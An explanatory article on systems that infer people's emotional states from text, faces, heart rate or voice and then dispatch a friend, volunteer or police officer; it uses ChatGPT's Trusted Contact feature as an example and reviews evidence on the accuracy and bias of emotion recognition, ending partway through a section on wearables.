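# AI systems that direct human helpers based on inferred emotional states

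## How a machine's reading of someone's feelings leads to a person being sent

Some computer systems estimate what a person is feeling and, when the estimate looks bad enough, ask someone else to act on it. They may use typed messages, a voice, a face on camera or a pulse measured at the wrist. The machine's estimate of what someone feels is *emotion inference*. The *watched person* is the one whose state the machine estimates, the *helper* is the one it alerts or instructs, and the *operator* is the company or institution that runs the system. A chatbot that consoles its user also responds to feelings, but it doesn't involve a helper. The helper may be a friend, a volunteer, a teacher or a police officer, and usually acts without seeing what the estimate was based on.

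In this invented example, the mechanics follow OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced an optional safety feature. A student names an old friend as her contact, and the friend accepts. Late one night some months later, the student types that she can see no point in going on. Monitoring software flags the conversation, and ChatGPT shows her a notice that it may alert her friend, with suggestions for how to start a conversation with the friend herself. A trained reviewer then reads what she wrote and judges the concern serious. OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. The friend gets a short message that gives the general reason, that suicide came up in a worrying way, and includes a request to check in. It doesn't quote the student. The friend calls, gets no answer, and then texts, much as OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises. Twenty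 minutes later the student calls back and they talk.

### The six steps

1. Sense: the system takes in a signal, here typed words.
2. Infer: software turns the signal into an estimate of the person's state.
3. Decide: software, a human reviewer or both settle whether the estimate is serious enough to ask for help.
4. Choose a helper: the operator's rules, or the watched person's earlier choice, fix who gets the request.
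5. Instruct the helper: the system sends that person some account of what is wrong and what to do.
6. Learn what happened: the outcome gets back to the operator, who can use it to correct the earlier steps.

A system can leave out the step where the helper reports back. OpenAI's guidance for contacts, for example, covers how to open the conversation, what to avoid saying and when to call the emergency services, but not how to tell the company what they found.

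### How an error travels

Each step mostly accepts the previous step's output without checking it, so an early mistake tends to reach the helper as if it were fact. The signal may be missing. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, Trusted Contact was not available in ChatGPT's voice mode. If the student had spoken her sentence aloud, the other five steps would have had nothing to work on. The signal may also be present but mean something else, for example if she is drafting a novel and the despair belongs to a character.

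Suppose the software scores the passage from the novel as real despair. The decision step then receives a high score with no indication that the text came from a novel. A human reviewer can correct this by reading the surrounding conversation. But according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers get only the conversations that the software has flagged, so they can cancel false alarms but cannot recover cases the software missed. Adding reviewers to a system of this design may increase the number of missed cases, because a reviewer may wrongly dismiss a real one.

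The right helper depends on what is wrong. A friend may help someone who is lonely, but someone who has taken an overdose needs an ambulance. If the inference is mistaken, even a sensible rule for choosing helpers will choose badly. The choice can also be wrong when the inference is right, since the friend the student named last year may be the person she has just fallen out with. If she had named nobody, ChatGPT could have urged her to call a helpline or a relative but, as NPR found, would not have alerted anyone.

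Uncertainty about the person's feelings tends to get lost when the system instructs the helper. The software had a score and the reviewer had a whole conversation, but the friend has only a few lines on a phone. OpenAI tries to convey some of the uncertainty by including a caution in its sample notification that the alert may not match what the person is feeling at that moment. The caution is honest, and it covers delay as well as error, since an hour after typing the message the student may be calmer or much worse. But the friend can't judge how likely the alert is to be wrong, so she will probably treat it as true until the student persuades her otherwise.

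If no one reports what happened after a helper was sent, software that wrongly treated a novel as a sign of despair will repeat the mistake, and an operator who counts only notifications sent will record the night as a success. Helpers' reports can mislead too. When the student tells her friend that she is fine, either the alarm was false or she is hiding something, and the friend may have no way to tell which.

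The chance that help arrives falls with each step that can fail. Suppose that, for a person in real danger, each of the first five steps succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This figure is only an illustration, since real failures are unlikely to be fully independent (someone who hides her distress from the software may also have named no contact), but it shows why the software's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often help arrives.

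### Who wants what

The watched person, the helper and the operator want different things from the same alert. The student wants help if she is in danger and otherwise wants to be left alone. Either way, she cares who finds out. Her friend wants to know enough to be useful, but doesn't want to be blamed if things go badly. The operator wants to prevent a death, but must also consider lawsuits, bad press, reviewers' wages and customers who may leave if they feel spied on.

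These interests conflict over small design choices. OpenAI does not show the friend the transcript, which protects the student's privacy but means the friend starts the conversation knowing only part of what happened. The company also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, which relieves the friend of a duty she could not fulfil. The threshold for an alert is harder to settle, because the operator sets it and other people bear most of the consequences. An operator that fears publicity over a death will set it low, so some watched people will get calls they did not need and some helpers will lose a night's sleep. If the operator is more worried about complaints, it will set the threshold high, and some people in danger will not get a call.

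The student chose her helper, and the helper agreed, but other arrangements divide the roles differently. ChatGPT's parental controls, which OpenAI describes as the forerunner of Trusted Contact, can alert a parent to signs of acute distress on a linked teenager's account, so the helper may also be the person who wanted the monitoring. A school that runs such software can be both operator and helper. When the helper is a police officer, the person being monitored has usually had no say.

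The student also knew about the arrangement, because she had switched the feature on and received the notice before any reviewer read her words. Influence is *covert* when an operator hides the existence, purpose or method of that influence from the person it affects. Both helpers and the people being watched can be influenced covertly.

### What sets the system off

The *trigger* is the signal or event that makes the system request help. It can be an observable event, something the person says, or a feeling that software infers from indirect signs.

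In *volunteer dispatch*, an emergency service alerts registered people nearby by phone so that they can act before the ambulance arrives. The trigger is a suspected cardiac arrest, such as when a man collapses on a station platform, and nobody has to infer what he is feeling. The person who takes the emergency call may be wrong about the cause, but the volunteer who gets there can see whether someone is lying on the ground.

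The student's sentence is a different sort of trigger. Software has to interpret it, because "I want to die" can be a plea, a joke, a song lyric or a complaint about an exam, and an estimate of her mood may help to tell these apart. But the words alone would give a friend reason to call her and ask what she meant. Sometimes no friend hears them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), by Rhitu Chatterjee, describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend, and later died. Cases like hers are much of the argument for letting software pass such statements on to a person.

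Software may infer distress from a frown recorded by a camera or a fast pulse recorded by a wristband, even when the person has said nothing and nothing has visibly happened to her. A frown or a fast pulse alone is no reason to send someone, so the alert depends entirely on the emotion inference. If the inference is wrong, there was no reason to send anyone. By contrast, a man lying on the platform or a chat message about dying would still be a reason to respond without any emotion inference.

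*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *reverse inference* for reasoning from a visible effect back to a hidden cause, and expresses it as a conditional probability. The system needs p(sadness | frown), the probability that someone is sad given that she is frowning. This is easy to confuse with p(frown | sadness), the probability that a sad person frowns. The two can differ greatly. If people also frown at small print and bright sunlight, most frowns may have nothing to do with sadness, even if every sad person frowns.

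The line between a statement and an inferred feeling can blur. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the chatbot to pick up subtle cues that build up within a conversation or across several, with short notes that carry earlier warning signs forward. This training is meant to make the chatbot's own replies safer, but when NPR asked about Trusted Contact, OpenAI's spokesperson also included indirect cues among the signs of risk that ChatGPT learns to recognise. An alert might therefore concern someone who never wrote that she wanted to die. The more an alert relies on accumulated hints, the more it resembles inferring a feeling from a frown.

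### Words for feelings

*Felt emotion* is what the person experiences. The student reports felt emotion when she says afterwards that she felt hopeless. *Displayed emotion* is what observers think her face, voice or words express. If her flatmate looks at her over breakfast and thinks she is tired, she displays tiredness, whatever she feels. The two can differ completely, as when an actor weeps without being sad. Barrett and colleagues make the same distinction. They use *facial movement* for what one can describe without guessing at its cause, such as lowered brows, and call a *facial expression* "perceiver-dependent" because the term already includes an observer's guess about the state behind the movement.

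Researchers usually measure felt emotion by asking people how they feel. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, a paper on research methods, calls self-report the most direct measure available and advises against treating it as interchangeable with data from the face or body. But people who intend to harm themselves may have strong reasons to say they are well, so self-report is least dependable in the cases these systems are meant to catch.

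Two further terms describe feelings without naming them. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is: relief is pleasant, dread unpleasant. *Arousal* is how calm or activated the person is: panic is high in arousal, drowsiness low. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* sets out the widely used map that combines them, Russell's circumplex model, which has four regions:

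| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | excitement, joy | fear, anger, stress |
| Low arousal | relaxation, serenity | sadness, depression, fatigue |

A fast pulse measured by the wristband is at best a sign of arousal, which occurs in both excitement and fear. Sadness and depression are in the table's low-arousal row, so a racing heart may be the wrong thing to watch for in someone whose despair is quiet. The table also has no square for danger. Many people are deeply sad but at no risk of harming themselves, so a system that correctly detects sadness can still send help to the wrong person.

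### Words for errors

Four measures describe how often a system is right. The examples use an imaginary school that monitors 1,000 pupils, 20 of whom are in serious distress. In one term, the software flags 60 pupils, including 15 of those 20.

- The *base rate* is the share of watched people who really are in the state the system looks for: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
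- *Specificity* is the share of people not in that state whom the system correctly leaves alone: 935 of 980, or about 95%.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are real cases: 15 of 60, or 25%.

Developers tend to quote sensitivity and specificity, and both can look good even when most alarms are false, as they are in this school. Altman and Bland (1994) point out in *Diagnostic tests 2*, a short note for doctors, that neither figure gives the probability that a test result is correct. Sensitivity is the proportion of pupils known to be in distress who trigger an alarm. As with the frown, a teacher who has just received an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the pupil is in distress. Positive predictive value gives that probability. It depends heavily on the base rate, so false alarms need a separate calculation.

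All these figures also assume that someone knows which pupils are really in distress. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that sensitivity and specificity should usually be used only to describe a test relative to a reference standard, which is whatever the tester accepts as the truth. Doctors can supply that standard for a cardiac arrest, but for an emotion the tester has to choose between what the people being watched report and what observers think they see. A sensitivity of 90% against observers' ratings means that the software flagged nine in ten of the cases where observers saw distress, but it doesn't show whether the observers were right.

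## Can feelings be read from a face?

Suppose the student's university put a camera in the library and ran software that labels faces as happy, angry or sad. The software could help decide whether to send someone only if it labelled her face as a careful observer would and her face showed what she felt. Software has become good at the labelling, at least for some emotions. But facial expressions are a much less reliable guide to feelings than most people assume, and more accurate labelling doesn't change that.

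### From a picture to a label

A typical face-reading system finds the face in each video frame, measures how its parts have moved, and turns the measurements into a label such as "sad", usually with a score. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 experiment, analyzed 45,231 videos of people's reactions at one frame per second. One program cut out the face, and another estimated 36 features, such as a raised brow or a hand over the face. The researchers then averaged each feature over the whole video. This method suits research on overall reactions, but a system meant to catch a moment of distress would need finer timing, since a half-second wince can fall between two frames.

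Most of those features come from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible face movements that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Each movement, or *action unit*, has a number: 1 raises the inner brows, 4 lowers the brows, 15 pulls down the corners of the lips. A coder records a lowered brow as 4 whether or not the person seems angry. Human coders need many weeks of training and then work frame by frame, so researchers want software to do it. According to Barrett and colleagues, programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest on everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%. Even that figure overstates how well the programs detect movements, because most movements are absent from most pictures and a program scores well by leaving them out. On a stricter measure, which counts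 both missed and falsely detected movements and runs from 0 to 1, they scored below 0.65. Newer programs have probably improved on this, but a library camera still records faces that are turned away, in shadow or half covered by a hand.

Many systems now skip measuring facial movements. A neural network labels the picture directly, and a *vision-language model*, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images as well as text, can answer a question about the face. This is convenient for the builder but makes an alarm harder to check. An operator with a list of movements can see that the label "angry" was based on a lowered brow, and that the person may have lowered it because they were reading.

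### Whose judgement the software learns

Emotion recognition software usually learns from labels that record someone's opinion of a picture. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) describes how researchers have collected them. For the JAFFE collection of 1998, ten Japanese women performed six expressions on request. Later collectors took clips from films, or searched the web for emotion words and had annotators label the pictures they found. AffectNet has roughly 300,000 web images labelled by hand, and RAF-DB has nearly 30,000. An annotator who marks a stranger's photograph "sad" is recording displayed emotion, without the stranger's own account of what they felt.

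Researchers often describe the web collections as "in the wild", which suggests that people were photographed unawares. Khan and Stinson sampled 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, and judged 46.5% and 35.3% of them to be posed. They had no established method for identifying posed pictures, so they relied on clues such as a recognisable actor in a scene, a plain studio background, or a straight look into the camera under artificial light. For smiles, they checked whether the cheeks were raised, which many researchers take as a mark of real enjoyment, but this clue is doubtful because people can raise their cheeks on purpose. The sample also had equal numbers of each emotion label, so the percentages don't describe the collections as a whole. Still, unless the count is very wrong, many of the sampled pictures were not spontaneous.

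Software reads posed expressions much better than spontaneous ones. Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research*, reviewed tests of the commercial programs of the time. The programs typically recognised 70% to 90% of standard posed expressions. When people reacted spontaneously to emotive pictures, two widely used programs distinguished pleasant from unpleasant reactions barely better than chance. Those programs are old now, but the difficulty isn't only technical. Someone posing sadness wants viewers to recognise it, whereas the student in the library doesn't and may be trying hard to look normal.

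### Four conditions for reading a feeling from a face

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for six common emotion categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Each has a predicted facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a frown for sadness. They set four conditions that an expression must meet before anyone can safely infer the emotion from it.

| Condition | What it would mean for a frown | What they found across the six categories |
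|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Sad people frown often | Weak for spontaneous faces |
| Specificity | People who are not sad seldom frown | Mostly unknown; clear failures in infants |
| Generality | Both hold across studies, settings and cultures | Limited, with large gaps in the evidence |
| Validity | Independent evidence confirms that the frowning person is sad | Almost never tested |

Reliability in this sense is the same as sensitivity. Barrett and colleagues count a rate of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They adapted these cut-offs from research on how people label photographs. The cut-offs are conventions and are not based on the harm done by missing a person in danger.

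The largest body of evidence they cite on reliability pools 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In a typical study, researchers show people something meant to evoke an emotion, usually check how they feel, and record their faces. The predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The results are far better for anger, fear and surprise when researchers ask people to pose the emotion, because people know what a frightened face, for example, is supposed to look like and can make one on request. But evidence that people share a common sad pose was weak, which is a problem for a system whose main purpose is to notice despair.

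Specificity matters just as much for an alarm, yet most studies never report how often the face appears without the emotion. The examples that Barrett and colleagues collect are not reassuring. In one experiment a masked stranger approached one-year-olds. Only 13% made the face predicted for fear, while 37% made movements that belong to the face for joy. Infants can't hide their feelings to be polite, so politeness alone doesn't explain why faces and feelings come apart. (Some of the infants may simply have liked the mask, which is the usual trouble with assuming that a situation produces a particular feeling.)

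Adults smile for social reasons as well as out of joy. Two field studies of winning judo fighters looked for the broad smile with wrinkled eyes that many people take as proof of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than a fighter's reported happiness did.

As for generality, Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured spontaneous face movements during emotional events in small, remote societies. Researchers have mostly shown people in these societies photographs of faces and asked what the expressions mean. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to signal fear as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception.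 These studies tested how people interpret other people's faces, not how their own faces move, but the results matter for face-reading software because it learns from people's interpretations. A university with students from forty countries can't assume that one group of annotators would label all their faces correctly.

Validity is the hardest condition to test because every available way of knowing whether someone is really sad relies on human judgement, either that person's own or someone else's. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the same facial movement means different things in different situations, and that the six predicted facial expressions are too unreliable to justify inferring anyone's emotional state from them.

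### A real link, but a loose one

Durán and Fernández-Dols followed their earlier pooled analysis with a new one, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). When they counted only complete predicted expressions, the average rate of co-occurrence was .13, or, as a proportion, about one emotional episode in eight. When they also counted partial expressions, it rose to .23. The correlation between how intensely people reported an emotion and how intensely their faces showed the predicted expression was .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

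In their reply, *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in earlier reviews in social and personality psychology. They also object to Durán and Fernández-Dols's decisions to leave studies that compare the same person at different moments out of the main analyses and not to count amusement as happiness. Witkower and colleagues argue that the link would look even stronger with those studies included.

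Much of this dispute is about what counts as "reliable". A correlation of .30 is respectable evidence that faces and feelings are connected at all, but it is a poor basis for a decision about one person. If we assume for simplicity that feelings and expressions both follow a normal distribution, then in a random pair of people, the one with the stronger expression also has the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

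In the imaginary school, where 20 of 1,000 pupils are in serious distress, suppose that each distressed pupil has one bad episode in front of the camera, and that the predicted face appears in 22% of such episodes. A system that relies on that face would catch four or five of the 20, even if it read every face perfectly. Running the camera all term would give it more chances to catch the others, but also more chances to flag the remaining 980, because they frown sometimes too.

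Some people have a resting face that looks gloomy, and others smile through almost anything. Software might therefore do better if it compared a person's face with her own usual expression rather than with a stranger's, but it would need to record her for weeks before it was useful.

### What actors do

Perhaps people in laboratories don't feel enough to move their faces much. Professional actors should be an easier case, since their job is to make feelings visible. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given actors detailed scenes to play. In one, a biker walks out of a bar just as a driver backs into his motorcycle. A group of 839 people rated the written scenes for 13 emotions without seeing the faces. Three experts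 coded the facial movements by hand because trained coders had found that the available software systematically misread certain movements.

Le Mau and colleagues then measured how closely each photograph matched the predicted face, with a score that runs from 0 to 1:

m = 2 × (movements that both faces share) / (movements in the photograph + movements in the predicted face)

One version of the predicted face for sadness combines action units 1, 4, 15 and 17. If an actor's photograph shows units 1, 4 and 7, the two faces share two units. The score m is twice the number of shared units divided by the total number in both faces, so m = (2 × 2)/(4 + 3) = 4/7, or about 0.57. Actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Sadness was not among them, although the books contained 50 sad scenes.

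Because the 13 categories might have been the problem, the researchers also used an algorithm to group the scenes by their ratings, and chose the grouping in which the faces were most alike. Of the 80 resulting groups, 34 had faces that were at least moderately consistent, but in only one of those did the faces resemble the predicted expression for a single emotion, fear. In another group, the actors shared a smile with raised cheeks and tightened eyelids, but the scenes covered happiness, interest, pride and surprise. Other participants rated the photographs differently when they could also read the scene.

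Still photographs leave out timing, and acting out a scene differs from living through it. But the actors were skilled and wanted an audience to understand them, and they rarely used the standard facial expressions. Someone who wants to hide a feeling has even less reason to use them.

### Would more categories help?

Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and like-minded psychologists argue that critics have tested too crude an idea. In a 2019 article that Barrett and colleagues quote, Keltner, Cowen and two co-authors count more than 20 distinct expressions and include signals from beyond the face. On this view, a scheme that assigns one fixed face to each of six emotions is bound to give weak results, because it discards most of the information.

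*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences among participants in North America, Europe and Japan. Six emotion categories cannot capture that much structure, and the finding makes it hard to argue that faces carry almost no information about feelings.

A pattern found across 45,231 videos doesn't show that a camera can tell how one student feels. Even a slight tendency stands out in a sample that large, but a system deciding whether to call her friend has one face and a few minutes. The operator would need to know how often a given pattern appears in students who are all right, and a list of dimensions doesn't supply that number. Context could help more. If the software had a record that she had just failed an exam, it could make a better guess about her frown. But then the operator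 has to collect her exam results, and possibly her messages and her movements around the campus. At some point the guess may depend mostly on the exam result, which a tutor could have acted on without a camera.

### Better than a second expert

The most impressive recent result comes from Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*. They tested eleven freely downloadable vision-language models on 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. For each emotion, they asked the model a single yes-or-no question about whether the face expressed it and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes".

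They scored agreement with weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. On the five emotions that the experts agreed about most, the score between two experts was 0.468. The models averaged 0.553 against an individual expert, and all eleven scored above 0.468. The average of three experts scored 0.563 against the fourth, and only one model exceeded that.

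The scores depended heavily on how the models were asked. When the same models wrote out their ratings as a list, their average fell to 0.425, below the level of a second expert. In the original benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about zero with a prompt that demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face, and 0.432 on the same pictures with a different prompt. Because a small change of wording can reduce a model from near-expert performance to random guessing, a builder has to test the exact prompt and scoring method that the finished system will use.

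The five emotions were elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude, which is a problem for anyone who wants to detect distress. Fear narrowly missed being included, and sadness was also left out. Across all 40 emotions, agreement among the experts was only 0.202, so for most emotions there was hardly any shared opinion for a model to match.

A deeper problem is that an image generator made the portraits, so there were no feelings for the experts or the models to get right or wrong. Hallmen and colleagues are clear that the ratings record how observers perceive a display. Their result is good evidence that a model can stand in for an observer on some emotions, but even a perfect score wouldn't be evidence about felt emotion.

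### Smiling faces with negative labels

Even when judged only on how well they label facial expressions, some systems do worse for some groups of people. Khan and Stinson ran two models on FairFace, a large collection of photographs labelled with the race that annotators perceived. One model was trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. They then examined 2,650 of the predictions. Among the faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23.4% of those perceived as white were in fact smiling, compared with 29.8% of those perceived as Latino, 33% as Black, 35.2% as Indian, 35.6% as East Asian and 37.7% as Southeast Asian.

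These figures are shares of the negative labels, not of all the people in the collection. Of every 100 people seen as Black whom the models gave a negative label, 33 were smiling. A smile doesn't prove that someone is happy, as the judo fighters show, but it is hard to defend labelling a smiling face "angry". Khan and Stinson chose roughly equal numbers for each combination of race and predicted emotion, so readers can't calculate from their figures how many false alarms a working system would raise in each group. They tested two specialised models, so the newer vision-language models need a separate audit.

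Such errors are more serious when the system sends someone in response. A false label leads to an awkward phone call if the helper is a friend, but it could get somebody hurt if the helper is a police officer who has just been told that a man is angry. On this evidence, that mistake would more often affect people who are not white.

### Checking the face against the person

Few tests compare the software's label with what people say they feel at the time. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) reports one such test, with 32 people in a moving simulator. Each person rode in a simulated self-driving car that drove either calmly or more aggressively, sometimes with a pedestrian crossing ahead. Throughout, they turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 to 10 while a webcam recorded their faces.

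The knob recorded clear discomfort in corners and under braking. With the aggressive style, the pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort. The passengers' faces showed almost none of this. The researchers could analyse the expressions of only 24 of the 32 people, and 15 of those had no detectable facial reaction to the critical event. Of the nine who reacted, eight showed a happy expression and four showed surprise. Fear was never anyone's dominant expression. An operator with only the webcam would have concluded that most passengers felt nothing and that several were enjoying themselves.

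The ride was unpleasant but not terrifying. Nobody pressed the emergency stop, and everyone knew it was a simulator, so real danger might have produced more visible fear. But van Elburg and colleagues also cite an earlier simulator study of critical driving situations, in which software labelled 94.3% of 31,180 passenger images neutral and none fearful.

Facial expressions can be a poor guide to feelings even in conversation, where people use their faces to communicate. Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, had 20 people aged 22 to 90 talk with a small humanoid robot for about five minutes at a time. One program analysed their faces while a language model analysed what they said. After each conversation, participants marked how they had felt on a chart of valence and arousal. They tended to keep what the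 researchers call a "poker face", looking serious and concentrated even when they reported feeling good. The analysis of their words was considerably more reliable than the analysis of their faces.

Twenty people is a small sample, and the comparison may favour the text analysis. The AI service that analysed the text also generated the robot's side of the conversation, with instructions to evoke a chosen emotion, so it had far more context than the face program. People may also move their faces less for a robot than for a friend. If so, a system that watches someone through a laptop would probably have the same problem, because a person alone at a screen isn't facing a friend either.

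Neither study recruited people in serious distress, so neither gives the sensitivity or specificity of a distress detector. They do show that software can miss ordinary discomfort, or pleasure, in people who are willing to report it. To show that a camera can find a student in despair, a developer would need to compare the software's alarms with careful interviews of the students it watched, including the many it never flagged. Until someone has done so, high agreement with expert raters on labelling facial displays is little evidence that the system can detect distress.

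## Can feelings be read from heart rate, skin or voice?

Wristbands appeal mainly because the signals they measure are hard to fake. The autonomic nervous system drives the heart and sweat glands largely without conscious control, so a student who can keep a straight face in front of a library camera still can't slow her pulse at will. But these signals are hard to interpret, because they indicate arousal better than valence (whether the feeling is pleasant), and most causes of arousal are no reason to call a friend. In speech, the words are usually more useful than the sound of the voice for telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones.

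### What the sensors measure

A watch measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back. Blood absorbs more of the light than the tissue around it, so the reflection dips with every beat. *Heart-rate variability* is how much the gap between beats varies. One common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between consecutive gaps. For gaps of 800, 850, 810 and 860 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −40 and 50, and the result is about 47 milliseconds. Under stress, the heart usually beats faster and with less variability.

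A skin-conductance sensor passes a tiny current across the skin. Sweat conducts electricity, so the reading rises when the sweat glands become active, which happens both when the body prepares for action and in hot weather. In *Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation*, Sakimura, Nagaya and colleagues (2025) followed office workers in winter and again from spring into summer. Of the five measurements they used to estimate arousal, minimum skin conductance had the least stable link with it. The researchers suggest that temperature, humidity and clothing are among the reasons.

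A microphone picks up the pitch of a voice, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and its loudness. People often speak higher and louder when they are frightened, but also when they are delighted or trying to be heard over background noise.

Eiko Fried, a psychologist quoted in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, lists fear, excitement, stress and sexual arousal among the causes of a faster heartbeat. Exercise also raises heart rate, but it is the easiest cause to rule out because a watch can measure movement. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* reports that the Garmin watch in that study withholds its stress score while the wearer is physically active. This prevents some false alarms when someone climbs stairs, but a student pacing her room in a panic may also get no score. A motion sensor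 also can't distinguish excitement from fear in people who are sitting still.

### A watch's stress score and the wearer's own report

Garmin watches compute a stress score of 0 to 100, mainly from heart rate and its variability. Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* calls 0 to 25 a resting state and anything above 75 high stress. The method is proprietary, and outsiders can't reproduce it.

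*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared readings from a Garmin watch with students' own reports. Students at Dutch institutions wore the watch for 85 days and answered questions on their phones four times a day, including how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with "I feel stressed right now". The researchers averaged the watch's readings over the half hour around each answer and tested whether the watch's score was higher when a student reported more stress than was usual for that student. The stress analysis had enough data from 730 students, and other analyses had enough from up to 781.

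| The student's report | The watch's reading | Change in reading per extra point reported | Standardised link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score, 0 to 100 | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | "Body battery" energy score, 0 to 100 | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 |
| Sleep quality | Hours asleep | About 20 minutes more | 0.26 |

The standardised link is the number of standard deviations by which the watch's reading changes when a student's report changes by one standard deviation. For stress, it is almost zero. If a student's reported stress went from the bottom of the scale to the top, her expected score on the watch would rise by about three points. That score was about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning, whatever she reported. An alarm that goes off at a fixed score would therefore respond far more to the time of day than to how stressed she felt.

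The link also varied from person to person. If the individual slopes follow a normal curve, as the researchers' model assumes, a higher score went with *less* reported stress for roughly a third of the students. The researchers tried 15 ways of matching the watch's readings to the answers, and the result barely changed.

A single question is a crude measure of stress, and these students mostly reported little of it, averaging 2.4 out of 7. The link might be stronger in people under severe strain, but Siepe and colleagues excluded anyone with moderate to severe depression or suicidal thoughts, so their data can't show whether it is.

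They suggest that bodily and felt stress may be different things. They cite a vaccination study in which the same watch model recorded raised stress for some time afterwards, even in people who reported no side effects. They also found unusually many scores at exactly 25, the top of the resting band, and suspect that the method is tuned to avoid telling customers too often that they are stressed. That may be good for a consumer product, but a builder who uses the score as a trigger inherits this tuning without knowing what it is.

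Excitement may explain part of the mismatch. In the preprint *Are you stressed or just excited?*, 95 students wore a Garmin watch for 28 days. The watch's stress score rose with positive emotions of moderate and high intensity, and showed no association with negative ones. A system that sent a friend whenever this score was high could often interrupt people who were enjoying themselves.

Heart rate alone may predict reported stress better than Garmin's stress score. Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, had 60 people alternate between rest and mentally stressful tasks in a laboratory. The Garmin score differed between tasks and rest, but it had only marginal value for predicting how stressed people said they were. Heart rate had the strongest link with their reports. It is easier to detect that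 someone is doing a hard task than to detect how they feel about it. The laboratory also removed much of what makes watch readings hard to interpret in daily life, so heart rate's advantage may not carry over. Still, builders have little reason to prefer a score with a secret formula to heart rate, which anyone can check.

### Testing on people the model has never seen

A developer could ignore the manufacturer's score and train a model on the raw signals. Published accuracies for such models are often above 90%, but they depend heavily on how the researchers split their data into training and test sets.

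Suppose a developer records 50 people, cuts the recordings into ten-second pieces and sets aside a random quarter for testing. Nearly every test piece then has a neighbour in the training data, from the same person and the same minute, a problem researchers call *leakage*. The model can score well by recognising the recording. If it has linked one person's heartbeat to a sad film, it can label the next ten seconds of that recording "sad" even if it has learned nothing about sadness that applies to other people.

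*Leave-one-subject-out* testing prevents this kind of leakage. With data from 50 people, the developer trains the system on 49, tests it on the one left out, and repeats the process until each person has been left out once. This matches a new user's first day, when the system has no earlier data from that person.

*Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (Irfan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that sorts ten-second pieces of heart recordings into positive and negative emotions. It was right 95.6% of the time for people whose data it had trained on, but 69.9% of the time for new people. The paper credits the higher figure to personalisation, which may explain part of it. But the training and test pieces came from the same recordings, so features specific to each recording could also have raised the accuracy. A fair test of personalisation would use recordings of the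 same people from a later day.

### Running is easy to detect, strong emotion is not

Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026), in *Take it Personally*, ran both kinds of fair test at Wrocław University of Science and Technology. They first trained an *encoder*, a network that turns ten seconds of pulse signal into a short list of numbers, on more than two million unlabelled segments recorded during the daily lives of 22 people. They then used it on 24 others, who had worn the same kind of watch and repeatedly answered whether they had felt an intense emotion a given number of minutes earlier. Their answers gave 3,066 labelled moments, 1,475 of them intense.

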